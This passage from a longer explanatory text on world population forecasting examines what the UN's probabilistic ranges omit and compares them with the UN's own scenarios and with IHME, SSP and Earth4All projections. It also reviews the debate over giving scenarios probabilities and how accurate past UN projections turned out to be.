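### What the range omits

The UN Population Division acknowledges that its simulations treat the size and age structure of the starting population, and past death and migration rates, as exact. If a country's last census overcounted its people by 10 per cent, all 2,000 of its simulated futures start 10 per cent too high, and the published range is no wider. This is a minor problem for the world total, since a 1 per cent error in the starting population would change the 2100 figure by only about 0.1 billion. For a country with poor censuses, it could matter more during the first decades than anything in the fertility model.

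The range also leaves out a larger uncertainty, the choice of model. All 2,000 futures come from one set of equations, in which every fertility decline eventually ends and fertility then moves towards a long-run level. A different set can fit the past equally well and give a different range. On the same data, Susmann and Alkema's learned curve gave 80 per cent intervals for national fertility 13 to 18 per cent wider than the UN curve's.

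The simulations also contain no breaks with past experience. The UN's analysts left the pandemic years out of the life expectancy model, so no simulated future includes a new pandemic that raises death rates everywhere at once. The simulations also omit a world war, a cheap treatment that slows ageing and a lasting baby boom across many countries. The published range therefore holds only if the next 75 years bring no kind of event that is absent from the data since 1950.

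The most important omission for 2100 is a shared error in the long-run fertility level. The interval from 1.33 to 1.85 may be too high for the rest of the world, because it is based on countries whose fertility has recovered at least once. A level of 1.2 outside sub-Saharan Africa would bring world population in 2100 close to the bottom of the UN's 95 per cent interval, and several large countries already have fertility that low.

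A rough calculation shows how much wider the range would be if it allowed for error in the assumed long-run fertility level. An interval from 9.0 to 11.4 billion corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.6 billion. Suppose the assumed level could also be wrong everywhere outside sub-Saharan Africa, with a standard deviation of 0.2 children per woman beyond what the model allows. That is modest, since the UN's own assumption has moved from 1.85 to 2.1 and then to 1.62 since 2008. This extra uncertainty would add an independent error of nearly 0.6 billion people. The combined standard deviation would be √(0.61² + 0.58²), or 0.84 billion, which widens the 95 per cent interval to about 8.5 to 11.8 billion.

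### The ranges for 2100 side by side

The table compares the published ranges. The 80 per cent intervals for the UN and IHME are approximated from their 95 per cent intervals, assuming roughly bell-shaped distributions.

| World population in 2100 (billions) | Central figure | 80 per cent interval | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN, 2024 | 10.2 | about 9.4–11.0 | 9.0–11.4 |
| IHME reference forecast, 2020 | 8.8 | about 7.5–10.7 | 6.8–11.8 |
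| Wittgenstein Centre medium scenario, 2024 | 9.9 | none | none |
| UN, 2014 | about 11 | 9.6–12.3 | |
| Expert-based forecast, 2001 | 8.4 | 5.6–12.1 | |

The Wittgenstein Centre's central figure is inside the 80 per cent intervals of both the UN and IHME. The UN's central figure is inside IHME's 80 per cent interval, but IHME's central figure is below even the UN's 95 per cent interval. The projection by Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick is also below the UN's 95 per cent interval, since it has the population peaking at about 9 billion in 2056 and falling by 2100. All the recent central figures are inside the 2001 interval.

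The UN and IHME therefore disagree less about the most likely total than about how certain it is. Only about one in 40 of the UN's simulated totals is below 9.0 billion, compared with more than half in Vollset and colleagues' simulations for IHME. But about one in six of IHME's totals is above the UN's central figure of 10.2 billion, so that outcome would be well within IHME's range. An outcome of 8.8 billion would fall below the UN's range and show that it had been too narrow.

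IHME's interval is twice as wide as the UN's, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 billion people compared with 0.6 billion. The extra width probably comes partly from forecasting schooling and contraception as well as fertility, and partly from a residual that can drift without returning to an average. A wider interval isn't necessarily better, since a wide enough range will contain any outcome. But two careful groups got these different widths from much the same data, so the width of a range depends on the modeller almost as much as the central figure does.

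### Averaging across models

One way to account for uncertainty about the choice of model is to pool simulations from different models. Sorting the totals from 1,000 UN paths and 1,000 IHME paths together gives a median of about 9.8 billion and a 95 per cent interval from roughly 7.1 to 11.5 billion. This interval is nearly twice as wide as the UN's because it includes the disagreement between the two models as well as the uncertainty within each.

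Pooling has to use whole distributions. Averaging only the two central figures gives 9.5 billion with no range, which hides the disagreement between them.

Choosing which models to pool and how to weight them is difficult. Equal weights are arbitrary, and testing the models against past data hardly helps to set better ones. The three best models that Ciganda and colleagues compared had almost the same errors over fifteen years, so those errors do not show which model will be most accurate in 75 years. Pooling must also exclude the Wittgenstein Centre's scenarios, because they have no probabilities, and it cannot correct errors the models share. A pooled range still reflects the uncertainty more fully than any single model's, provided that readers do not take it for an upper limit on that uncertainty.

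### A range from past totals alone

Swanson and Tayman have proposed a much simpler method that adds a range to a finished projection. In *A new approach to probabilistic population forecasting with an application to Estonia* (2025), they fit an ARIMA model, which extends a series using its own recent changes and their typical errors, to a country's yearly population density since 1950. They then give the existing projection a range with the same percentage width as the range around the model's density forecast.

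For Estonia in 2050, the ARIMA model gives 25.3 people per square kilometre, with a 95 per cent interval from 14.5 to 36.0, or about 42 per cent either side. Applying the same percentage margins to the US Census Bureau's projection of 970,580 people gives a range of about 559,000 to 1,382,000. Swanson and Tayman consider 95 per cent intervals too wide to be useful and recommend 66 per cent intervals, which would give a range of about 761,000 to 1,180,000.

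The method is easy to run and explain, but it does not account for age structure. Most of the Estonians of 2050 are already alive, and a fall from the 1.14 million projected for 2030 to 559,000 would mean losing half the population in 20 years. The method also gives no ranges for births, deaths or age groups. Its population ranges are not consistently wider or narrower than those of the Bayesian method. In Washington State, its range was wider for Ferry County, with about 7,500 people, and much narrower after 20 and 30 years for King County, with about 2.7 million.

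Swanson and Tayman report a range for world population that is similar to the UN's but somewhat wider. They do not claim that their method is more accurate. It is mainly useful as a cross-check. Their model does not use fertility, and its wider range fits the other evidence that the UN's range is too narrow.

### Extending the range to 2300

Climate economists need even longer projections. One more tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet for centuries, so to estimate the damage it does, they have to assume how many people will be alive over that time. Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, DC, therefore commissioned population projections to 2300, and Raftery and Hana Ševčíková extended the UN's model to produce them. Rennert and colleagues (2021) describe the result in the *Brookings Papers on Economic Activity*.

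The institute asked nine demographers to review a first version. They broadly supported the method but agreed that the fertility range was far too narrow. The lower limit of the 95 per cent interval for the world's TFR in 2300 was 1.66, and the reviewers suggested 1.2 as more plausible. They also wanted a probability distribution for migration and limits on population density to prevent absurd results in some countries.

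The modellers addressed the first objection by adding a worldwide random walk, a term that raises or lowers fertility in all countries together and does not tend to return to zero. Its standard deviation grows with the square root of time. If the term typically changed by 0.03 children per woman in each five-year step, its standard deviation would be 0.12 after 80 years and 0.22 after 280. In the UN's model, fertility tends to return to a fixed level, so uncertainty about it eventually stops growing.

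Because the random walk builds up slowly, it hardly affects this century, and the results up to 2100 agree closely with the UN's. By 2300 the range is enormous:

| World population in 2300 | Billions |
|---|---|
| Median | 7.5 |
| 90 per cent interval | 2.8–20.5 |
| 95 per cent interval | 2.3–25.8 |
| 98 per cent interval | 1.7–33.9 |

The 95 per cent interval comes from the slides that Rennert and colleagues (2021) presented with the paper. Its upper end is 11 times its lower end, compared with 1.3 times for the UN's interval for 2100.

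Compounding explains the difference. Over two centuries, or about seven generations, births fall to 34 per cent of their starting level if the TFR averages 1.8 and grow to 255 per cent if it averages 2.4. The UN's 2004 study found the same sensitivity. UN News, in *World population in 2300 could stabilize at 9 billion, UN estimates*, reported that fertility a quarter of a child below the two-child norm would lead to 2.3 billion people, and a quarter of a child above it to 36.4 billion.

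Rennert and colleagues note that this range is surprisingly close to their own 98 per cent interval, although the 2004 study attached no probabilities to its scenarios. They suspect that the UN's highest figure was so high because fertility moved in the same direction in every country. Their random walk also moves all countries together, so the agreement is weaker support for their interval than it seems.

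The median deserves as much scrutiny as the range. A fall from about 10 billion people in 2100 to 7.5 billion in 2300 is a decline of only 4 per cent per generation, which corresponds to a TFR of about 2.0. That is well above the level at which the UN expects most countries to settle. This may be partly because countries with higher fertility make up a growing share of the world's population. If half of all women have 1.6 children and the other half have 2.2, the average is 1.9. After seven generations, the second group has nine out of ten births, and the average has risen to 2.1 although neither group's fertility has changed.

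This effect depends on some countries staying above replacement for centuries. In a scenario by Gietel-Basten and colleagues, the whole world converges to a TFR of about 1.5. If that continued for a century after 2200, the population would fall to about a billion or less, below the bottom of the 98 per cent interval. Thus, even after nine experts had asked for a wider range, the world had a less than 1 per cent chance in the simulations of settling permanently at a fertility rate that much of Europe has already fallen below.

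## Scenarios: how they are built and what they can bound

Scenario makers assume a fertility rate, so they can easily examine a world that settles at today's European fertility, which the simulations to 2300 hardly ever produced. But they cannot say how likely that result is.

### The UN's thirteen scenarios

The UN's 2024 edition has thirteen scenarios, including the medium one. For each scenario, the UN Population Division chooses one assumption each about fertility, mortality and migration, then runs the cohort-component method once.

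| Scenario | Fertility | Mortality | Migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| High and low (two scenarios) | Half a child above or below medium | Medium | Medium |
| Constant fertility | Stays at 2024 level | Medium | Medium |
| Instant replacement | Replacement from 2024 | Medium | Medium |
| Fewer teenage births (three scenarios) | Medium, with lower rates for teenagers | Medium | Medium |
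| Constant mortality | Medium | Stays at 2024 level | Medium |
| No change | Stays at 2024 level | Stays at 2024 level | Medium |
| Zero migration | Medium | Medium | None |
| Instant replacement, zero migration | Replacement from 2024 | Medium | None |
| Momentum | Replacement from 2024 | Stays at 2024 level | None |

The three scenarios for teenage births are new. In the first, births to girls under 18 stop at once. In the second, birth rates below age 20 fall by 20 per cent a year until there are fewer than 10 births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 19, which takes 11 years in a country that starts at 100. The third has the same decline, but half of the missing births take place ten years later. Comparing the second and third shows how much the projections depend on whether young women delay children or forgo them.

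Several of the other scenarios exist mainly so that demographers can subtract one from another. The medium total minus the zero-migration total gives the effect of migration, which for the world in 2100 was only 12 million people in the 2022 edition. Replacing medium fertility with instant replacement fertility then gives the effect of fertility, holding death rates constant gives the effect of mortality, and the remainder is momentum. The amounts depend partly on the order of the steps. Five more years of life add 500 million people to a world with 100 million births a year and 650 million to one with 130 million, so the effect of mortality appears larger if the demographer removes it while births are still high.

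### Half a child in every country

The high scenario adds 0.25 children per woman to the medium TFR in 2024–2028, 0.4 in 2029–2033 and 0.5 from 2034 on, in every country. The low scenario subtracts the same amounts. Population Connection's *UN population scenarios* describes the 0.5 difference as every second woman having one child more, or one fewer, than expected.

The table estimates the effect on the 2100 total with the same blocks of birth years as the earlier calculations.

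| Year of birth | Medium (billions alive in 2100) | Low: change in births | Low (billions) | High: change in births | High (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2024 | 1.2 | 0% | 1.2 | 0% | 1.2 |
| 2024–2051 | 3.3 | −20% | 2.6 | +20% | 4.0 |
| 2052–2079 | 3.4 | −40% | 2.1 | +49% | 5.1 |
| 2080–2100 | 2.3 | −52% | 1.1 | +77% | 4.1 |
| Total | 10.2 | | 7.0 | | 14.4 |

The high scenario is further from the medium than the low one is, because extra births compound and missing births cannot fall below zero.

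If every country instead kept its 2024 fertility, the world total would be still larger, at about 17 billion in 2100. Sub-Saharan Africa would grow by about 2.6 per cent a year, from 1.2 billion people to roughly 9 billion. The UN's own set of scenarios therefore extends beyond the range between its high and low scenarios.

The scenarios range from 7.0 to 14.4 billion, about three times the width of the UN's 95 per cent interval of 9.0 to 11.4 billion. Their range is wider because they shift every country together in every year, while errors in the simulations behind the interval partly cancel between countries and over time.

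For a single country, errors in other countries can't offset the error, so a margin of half a child can be too narrow. For Burkina Faso, for example, the mean TFR in 2100 is about 2.2, so a high scenario would reach only about 2.7, but a tenth of the model's paths are above 3.3.

China falls between these cases. The UN's central TFR for 2054 is 1.2, so the low and high scenarios have 0.7 and 1.7, close to the 95 per cent interval's limits of 0.6 and 1.7. In South Korea, where the TFR is about 0.8, the half-child adjustment is more than half the current rate. A reader therefore cannot tell from the label "high" or "low" alone whether a figure is very unlikely or fairly ordinary.

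### Five storylines for climate research

The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) start from a description of how the world might develop, and their makers then choose population assumptions to fit. KC and colleagues give these for the 2024 update:

| Storyline | Fertility | Mortality | Migration | Schooling | Population in 2100 (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1, sustainability | Low | Low | Medium | Fast expansion | 7.4 |
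| SSP2, middle of the road | Medium | Medium | Medium | Past average trend | 9.9 |
| SSP3, fragmentation | High | High | Low | Enrolment rates stop rising | 14.5 |
| SSP4, inequality | High in high-fertility countries, low elsewhere | High in high-fertility countries, medium elsewhere | Medium | A highly educated elite, little schooling for many others | 13.3 |
| SSP5, conventional development | Low | Low | High | Fast expansion | About the same as SSP1 |

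"High" fertility means that women at each level of schooling have 20 per cent more children than in the medium scenario by 2040, and 25 per cent more from 2060. "Low" fertility means they have fewer by the same percentages, except that in SSP1 and SSP5 the reduction is half as large in countries where fertility is already low. The researchers reason that prosperity in these two storylines would make it easier to have children in those countries.

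Under high mortality, life expectancy rises by one year less per decade than in the medium scenario, and under low mortality by one year more. By 2100, life expectancy is therefore about 15 years higher in SSP1 than in SSP3. High migration is twice the medium rate, and low migration is half the medium rate.

Schooling adds to the effect of the fertility assumption. In the earlier example for Kenya, the TFR was 2.5 if schools expanded and 3.0 if they did not. SSP3 assumes that they do not and also raises birth rates at every level of schooling by a quarter, so the TFR would be 3.7, about 50% above the medium scenario. The UN's high scenario, which adds half a child, would have a TFR of 3.0. In a high-fertility country, a percentage increase combined with stalled schooling therefore allows for much slower progress than a fixed half-child increase does.

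The schooling assumptions are more moderate than the storylines might suggest. The fast expansion in SSP1 and SSP5 is the average of the past trend and a path on which all countries achieve universal secondary schooling by 2030. KC and colleagues call the second path unrealistic for countries with very little schooling. Under that path, Niger overtakes Germany in the share of secondary-school leavers who continue to post-secondary education. Even in SSP3, more than half of the world's adults have at least upper secondary education in 2100, because today's young people are better educated than their elders.

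Part of SSP4's total of 13.3 billion comes from an outdated classification of countries rather than from inequality. KC and colleagues divide the world into 63 low-fertility and 137 high-fertility countries using data for 2005–2010, and they kept this division although many Latin American and South-East Asian countries would now change groups. Brazil still counts as a high-fertility country, so SSP4 raises its birth rates by a quarter, although its TFR is now 1.52.

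Only SSP2's total is within the UN's 95 per cent range, so the other four are all very unlikely if the UN's model is right. But climate researchers designed the SSPs to differ in how hard it would be to cut emissions and to adapt to warming, not to cover a stated share of possible futures. Both are hard in SSP3, which has many poor people and little cooperation between countries. In SSP5, adapting is easy and cutting emissions is hard, because people are rich, well educated and dependent on fossil fuels.

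Researchers feed a storyline's population, schooling and income into models of energy and land use, which calculate emissions. They then combine the result with one of the Representative Concentration Pathways, which describe how much greenhouse gas accumulates in the atmosphere. IIASA released updated population and income projections for the SSPs in 2025 and planned to publish the matching energy and emissions results in 2026. Its set also includes variants of SSP2 with no migration and with double migration.

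In scenarios built on consistent storylines, a smaller population need not mean lower emissions. SSP5 has almost the smallest population of the five scenarios but the highest emissions if governments adopt no climate policy. The population projections do not include any effect of warming on death rates or international migration, so people in a very hot SSP5 world still gain an extra year of life expectancy per decade. KC and colleagues want a future version to include such feedback.

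### Low fertility after 2100, and late rebounds

The SSPs and the UN's scenarios stop in 2100, when the effects of low fertility have only begun to accumulate. *Long-term population projections*, by Dean Spears and three co-authors (2024), follows the UN's 2022 medium scenario, without migration, until 2100. After that, each country's birth rates move by 3 per cent every five years towards one worldwide TFR, and life expectancy rises to 100.

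If the worldwide TFR is 1.2, the present level in East Asia, the population falls to 1 billion in 2340 and to half a billion 40 years later. By 2280 there are about 10 million births a year, compared with 135 million in 2022. The population is also very old, with 150 people over 65 for every 100 of working age, three times Japan's ratio in 2019. Raising life expectancy to 120 hardly changes the decline, because nearly all the added years come after the age at which women have children.

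The study then models a return of fertility to replacement. The population settles at about 8 billion if the return begins in 2125, but can settle as low as 2 to 4 billion if it begins in 2175, depending on how low fertility was before.

Replacement fertility keeps each generation as large as the one before but does not restore the people missing from earlier generations. In this study, replacement is about 2.05 children per woman. At a TFR of 1.66, the study's main case, each generation is 1.66 ÷ 2.05 = 0.81 times as large as its parents' generation. Returning to replacement one generation later therefore makes the final population 19 per cent smaller, and returning one year later makes it 0.7 per cent smaller.

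To undo the loss, fertility would have to rise above replacement. After two generations at a total fertility rate (TFR) of 1.66, a generation is about 66 per cent of its original size. To return to that size in two more generations, each would have to be 1.23 times as large as the one before, which requires a TFR of about 2.5. Very few countries have risen to that level from well below two.

The calculation's conclusions depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is the starting population. If the century ended with 9 billion people instead of 10.3 billion, the population would settle at a correspondingly lower level. The second is that all countries converge to the same TFR, which leaves out the growing share of high-fertility groups that raises the average in the simulations to 2300. The study cites Tom Vogl (2020), who found that large families pass on their fertility too weakly for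 this growing share to change the total by much. That evidence is reasonable over a few generations, but nobody has data on whether the finding holds for three centuries.

The researchers attach no probabilities to their scenarios because doing so would "communicate false precision". Their introduction nevertheless cites a simulation by Raftery and Ševčíková in which the world's TFR has a 90 per cent chance of being below replacement in 2250. That figure is a reason to study sustained low fertility, and the scenarios work out its consequences.

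### Earth4All and income as the driver

Earth4All's *People and Planet* (2023) gives much lower totals for this century. Earth4All is a group of researchers and economists whose work follows on from *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study for the Club of Rome. Their model covers population together with the economy, food, energy and climate.

The birth rate in the model depends on income per person. The modellers fitted a curve to data for ten world regions since 1980 and treat income as a stand-in for women's schooling, access to contraception and social mobility. When extended into the future, the curve led to almost no births and human extinction before 2300, so they added a minimum birth rate. In support, they cite the Nordic countries, where they say fertility is stable despite rising incomes.

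| | Too Little Too Late | Giant Leap |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Decisions continue as they have since 1980 | Large programmes on poverty, inequality, women's position, food and energy |
| Peak population | 8.8 to 9 billion | 8.5 billion |
| Population in 2100 | 7.3 billion | about 6 billion |
| Income per person in 2100 | $42,000 | 21 per cent higher |

The dates of the peaks are unclear because the text gives 2046 and 2040, while the chart descriptions place both in the 2050s.

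Earth4All's business-as-usual scenario, Too Little Too Late, gives a total close to the UN's low scenario. Jane O'Sullivan criticized the result in *The imaginary world of Earth4All's low population projections*, an article for the Overpopulation Project, which campaigns for smaller populations. She objects that the group discloses only births per 1,000 people, not its minimum birth rate or its fertility rates. In sub-Saharan Africa, births per 1,000 people fall from about 35 to 6 by 2100 in Too Little Too Late, and to about 2 in Giant Leap.

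A rough conversion supports her. Suppose the region has aged until women of 15 to 49 are only 15 per cent of its people. Six births per 1,000 people would then mean 40 births per 1,000 of these women each year, or 1.4 children per woman over 35 years. Two births per 1,000 people would mean about half a child per woman, in a region where women now have more than four. No large country has ever had fertility that low. In the model, the Middle East has around 15 births per 1,000 people, although its incomes are higher than this region's.

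O'Sullivan also objects that lower fertility makes countries richer, not the other way round. She finds no relation between a country's income and the speed of its fertility decline, and attributes the decline "overwhelmingly" to family planning programmes. She is probably right that income is a poor guide to the speed of decline. Thailand's TFR is 0.87 and Colombia's about 1, well below that of much richer countries. But these examples also weaken her conclusion that the projection must be far too low, since fertility in both countries fell without a new family planning campaign. Her claim about the programmes goes beyond the evidence, although Liu also estimated a larger effect for contraception than for schooling.

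Earth4All concedes that past data cannot decide between models, because most of them fit the past about equally well. The group used both scenarios again in a later peer-reviewed paper, which it summarizes in *Human wellbeing on a finite planet towards 2100*. Its business-as-usual population total could still prove right if fertility in middle-income countries keeps falling towards one child per woman. The model reaches that total by a different route, relying on rising incomes and projecting improbably few births in Africa.

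### Should scenarios come with probabilities?

Many demographers have argued that an institution that publishes a range should say how likely the range is to contain the outcome. Keilman, Pham and Hetland (2002) made this argument in *Why population forecasts should be probabilistic*, using Norway as their example. The year before, in *Norway's uncertain demographic future*, they had used a time-series model to estimate the probability that future fertility would fall within the range assumed by Norway's statistical office. It was 46 per cent in 2010, 31 per cent in 2030 and 24 per cent in 2050. For life expectancy, the probability rose from about a third in the first decade to just over 60 per cent in 2050. The official forecast gave users only a high and a low alternative, from which they could not have worked out these probabilities.

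Another objection is that one pair of scenarios cannot describe the uncertainty of several quantities at once. The economist Ronald Lee is one of its best-known proponents, with *Probabilistic approaches to population forecasting* (1998). Suppose that a country could have 45 or 80 million people of working age in 2100, depending on fertility, and 20 or 30 million old people, depending on mortality. A forecaster who wants a wide range for the total combines high fertility with long lives, and low fertility with short ones:

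| Fertility | Lives | Working age and old (millions) | Old people per 100 of working age |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Long | 110 | 38 |
| Low | Short | 65 | 44 |
| High | Short | 100 | 25 |
| Low | Long | 75 | 67 |

The pair in the top two rows makes the total population look very uncertain and the pension burden almost fixed, at 38 to 44 old people per 100 of working age. The other two combinations, which the forecaster left out, give 25 and 67, so a pension ministry that relied on the published pair would greatly underestimate the uncertainty. SSP1 and SSP3 have the opposite bias. SSP1 combines few births with long lives, and SSP3 combines many births with short ones, which widens the range of age structures and narrows the range of totals.

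When a forecaster gives no probabilities, readers also supply their own. Population Connection, for example, calls the central projection "most likely" when explaining the UN's scenarios. The outer two scenarios on a chart of three likewise look like limits.

Joshua Goldstein's *Simpler Probabilistic Population Forecasts* shows that, under certain assumptions, forecasters can choose high and low scenarios whose results match the interval from a full simulation. For the world, the matching scenarios would raise or lower fertility in every country by about a sixth of a child per woman, instead of half a child, and give populations of roughly 11.4 and 9.0 billion in 2100. This improvement would take little extra work for an office that already produces scenarios. But a sixth of a child would be far too small a change for Burkina Faso, so the UN would need different steps for the world and for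 each country.

The argument for leaving probabilities out of scenarios came largely from climate research. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published a set of emissions scenarios without saying which were more likely. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in 2001 that policymakers could not judge the danger without probabilities and would otherwise make up their own. He also showed that the apparent chance of severe warming depended on which scenarios one selected and averaged.

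The SSPs have the same problem. The average of all five totals for 2100 is about 10.5 billion people, but without SSP4 it is 9.8 billion, and the storylines give no basis for choosing between the two averages.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakicenovic, who had worked on the IPCC scenarios, replied in the same journal. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated observations, whereas the world's social future will happen once and depends on choices people have yet to make. In their view, a probability attached to such a future would only be an opinion that looks like a measurement. Schneider answered that opinions were unavoidable and that the experts who had built the scenarios could at least give informed ones. If they refused, he argued, less informed people would give theirs instead.

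For population, the strength of each argument depends on how far ahead the projection runs. Demographers have observed fertility decline in well over a hundred countries, and models fitted to part of that record can forecast the rest, so a probability for 2040 rests on substantial evidence. The UN has only short records from 39 countries for estimating the level at which fertility eventually settles, and there are no observations for the 23rd century. The National Academies' *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) suggested that different horizons may need different methods, because uncertainty compounds very little in the first 25 years or so.

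Grübler and Nakicenovic's point about choices also applies more strongly to some questions than to others. A government deciding whether to build schools needs to know what would happen with and without them, not the probability that it will build them. IHME's alternative paths for schooling and contraception provide this kind of information.

### Conditional forecasts

Probabilities and "what if" questions can be combined. Sanderson, Scherbov and colleagues, in *Conditional Probabilistic Population Forecasting*, proposed this for policymakers who prefer to think in alternatives. The forecaster fixes the part that the question is about and leaves everything else uncertain. In practice, there are three steps:

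1. Simulate thousands of futures in the usual way.
2. Sort them by the condition, for example whether fertility was high, medium or low.
3. Work out a separate median and interval for each group.

The long-run fertility level outside sub-Saharan Africa makes a good example. The UN's interval for that level, from 1.33 to 1.85, corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.13 children. Across this interval, each 0.1 changes the 2100 total by about 0.29 billion people, so the level contributes a standard deviation of 0.38 billion. The standard deviation of the whole projection is 0.61 billion. Removing the part due to the long-run level leaves √(0.61² − 0.38²), or about 0.47 billion, for everything else. The conditional forecasts are then:

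| Condition: long-run level outside sub-Saharan Africa | Central figure for 2100 (billions) | 95 per cent interval | Chance of more than 10 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 9.4 | 8.5–10.3 | 10% |
| 1.62 | 10.2 | 9.3–11.1 | 66% |
| 1.85 | 10.9 | 10.0–11.8 | 97% |
| None | 10.2 | 9.0–11.4 | 63% |

Each row depends on an assumption, as a scenario does, but also has a range. A reader who doubts that fertility will recover can use the first row and ignore the others. The calculation is simplified, since it assumes bell-shaped distributions and a level that shifts by the same amount everywhere outside the region.

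Simulations with a lot of schooling may also have low child mortality and high incomes. Their smaller populations would then reflect all three, so comparing them with other simulations would overstate the effect of expanding schooling alone. Liu and Raftery avoided much of this difficulty by first estimating the separate effects of schooling and contraception, then imposing the goals on the simulations.

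Sanderson and colleagues also used conditional forecasts to estimate how much later forecasts might differ from today's. If a third of the variance in the UN's projection for 2100 is resolved by 2040, the change in the central figure between today's edition and the 2040 edition would have a standard deviation of 0.35 billion. The 2040 figure would have only about a 2 per cent chance of being below 9.5 billion. A government could use such an estimate to decide whether to act now or wait for better information.

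The UN's latest revisions also provide a check on its range. Its central figure for 2100 fell by 0.7 billion, to 10.2 billion, in the five years between the 2019 and 2024 editions. Even if all the uncertainty were resolved by 2040, the UN's present range would imply only a 13 per cent chance of another fall that large, to 9.5 billion or below.

### When a user needs an average, and when a story

The social cost of carbon, the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide, is an average over possible futures, so economists cannot calculate it without assigning probabilities to those futures. Using only the central population can give the wrong average. Suppose that the world in 2300 is equally likely to have 3, 7.5 or 20 billion people and that the damage rises in proportion to population. The average population is 10.2 billion, so the expected damage is 36 per cent higher than the middle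 figure alone would give. Rennert and colleagues therefore needed probabilities, even uncertain ones.

Planning pension reserves and school buildings poses a similar problem, because an error in one direction does more harm than an error in the other. If a missing classroom does four times as much harm as an empty one, a ministry should build enough classrooms to have an 80 per cent chance of meeting demand. It can estimate how many that is from a probabilistic projection, but not from a high scenario of unknown likelihood.

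Large climate models take so much computer time to run that modellers can simulate only a few futures, so they could not use thousands of simulated populations. They also need population, schooling, income and energy use to be consistent with one another, which separate probability distributions for each would not ensure. Using the same few storylines lets a team studying crops in India compare its results with those of a team studying floods in the Netherlands.

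Planners can also use scenarios to test whether a plan would survive a future they consider unlikely. A city's planners can design its water supply to cope with SSP3 without expecting the world population to reach 14.5 billion, if they decide that running out of water would be bad enough to justify the extra cost.

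## How earlier projections have turned out

Many old population forecasts have now run for 10, 25 or even 40 years, so demographers can compare them with what happened. Nobody can yet check a probability given for the world's population in 2100. The UN's first probabilistic projections date from 2014, which leaves little more than a decade of outcomes to check them against.

### The record since the 1950s

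The National Academies compared the UN's forecasts of world population in 2000 with the UN's 1998 estimate of 6.06 billion. Every forecast was too high, by 2.8 per cent on average. The errors ranged from 1 per cent for the 1996 forecast to 7 per cent for the 1968 forecast. The 1958 forecast, 6.28 billion, was 3.6 per cent too high.

An error of a few per cent in projected total population can be a large share of the projected growth. The 1968 forecast, which started from 1965, projected that the world would add 3.2 billion people by 2000. The actual increase was about 2.7 billion.

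The UN has since raised its estimate of world population in 2000 to about 6.2 billion, according to the Centre for Population's *UN World Population Projections*, an Australian government note on the 2024 edition. Against that figure, the 1958 forecast was only 1 to 2 per cent too high and the 1968 forecast about 5 per cent too high. The revision largely explains why a later evaluation, Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023), is more favourable. It puts most world projections since 1968 within 1 to 2 per cent of the latest estimates and none more than 5 per cent out.

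Forecasts from the early 1950s were much worse. Keilman (1998), in *How Accurate Are the United Nations World Population Projections?*, found that the first two UN projections started with too small a population and assumed too little growth. China's 1953 census alone forced the UN to add 100 million people to its starting population. Keilman credits the later improvement to better data and fewer unforeseen falls in birth rates. The National Academies found only weak signs of improvement after 1970. Newer forecasts for 2000 were closer mainly because they were made nearer to that year.

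Some of the accuracy was luck. The 1968 forecast for 1980 was 4.46 billion, and the actual population was 4.44 billion. Keilman shows that the forecast growth rate was too low until 1975 and too high afterwards, so the projected population happened to cross the real one in 1980.

| Years ahead | World total, typical error | Single country, average error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1–2% | about 7% |
| 25 | 1–2%, about 5% at worst | about 14% |
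| 42 (the 1958 forecast only) | 3.6%, or 1–2% against the present estimate | |
| 50 | perhaps 8% | about 27%, if errors keep growing at the same pace |

The last row is an extrapolation. The National Academies found that the average error for countries grew by about 2.5 percentage points with every five years of projection and reached 17 per cent at 30 years, where the data stop. The world figure comes from a forecast for 2050, so its error is not yet known. The UN's 1998 edition projected 8.9 billion people in that year, and the Population Reference Bureau (2001) reported that the projection had risen to 9.3 billion within two years. If the current projection of 9.64 billion is right, the 1998 edition was 8 per cent too low, so the errors have not always been in the same direction.

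### Why the world is easier than its parts

Projections for the world tend to be more accurate than those for individual countries, because an overestimate for one country can offset an underestimate for another and migration does not change the world total. Projections also tend to be more accurate for large countries. Twenty years ahead, the average error was 4 per cent for countries of 100 million people or more, which hold about 60 per cent of the world's population, and 19 per cent for countries of under a million.

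A projection can be far off for one country with little effect on the world total. Nigeria's 1991 census counted 88 million people, 35 million fewer than expected. The shortfall was more than a quarter of Nigeria's expected population but well under 1 per cent of the world's.

Migration causes much of the error in country forecasts. The National Academies found that the UN and the World Bank had predicted the direction of net migration correctly in only 60 per cent of cases, not much better than chance. In the Middle East and North Africa, where workers moved suddenly to the oil states, forecasts 25 years ahead were off by almost 25 per cent on average. Fertility errors contributed about as much as migration errors, and three to four times as much as mortality errors.

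Age groups are also harder to forecast than totals. In projections for Europe and Northern America 15 years ahead, the UN had 12 per cent too many children under five and 12 per cent too few people aged 80 or over, because it had expected higher birth rates and higher death rates among old people than occurred. For people aged between about 15 and 64, the errors for major regions were no more than 2 per cent, since nearly all of them had already been born when the projections were made. Errors for the young and the old can cancel out in the total. With 12 per cent errors, a country with 5 million people in each group would have 600,000 fewer children and 600,000 more old people than forecast, but its total population would match the forecast.

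In sub-Saharan Africa, the errors were in the opposite direction. Long-range fertility forecasts were somewhat too low, and forecasts of life expectancy 20 years ahead were almost five years too high, partly because of HIV/AIDS. The extra births and deaths partly offset each other there as well.

### The UN's figure for 2100 from 2010 to 2024

The projected world population for 2100 has changed far more between editions than the record of shorter-range projections would suggest. The table shows the projection from seven editions, along with Africa's share of the total.

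| Edition | World in 2100 (billions) | Africa in 2100 (billions) | Main source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 10.1 | 3.6 | |
| 2012 | 10.9 | 4.2 | Fertility in Africa fell more slowly than expected |
| 2015 | 11.2 | 4.4 | Higher projections for Africa and Asia |
| 2017 | 11.2 | 4.5 | A lower figure for Asia offset a higher one for Africa |
| 2019 | 10.9 | 4.3 | Faster fertility decline, mostly in Africa |
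| 2022 | 10.4 | 3.9 | Lower fertility in Africa and China; new model with one-year steps |
| 2024 | 10.2 | 3.8 | Lower fertility in China, and lower projections for Africa and Latin America |

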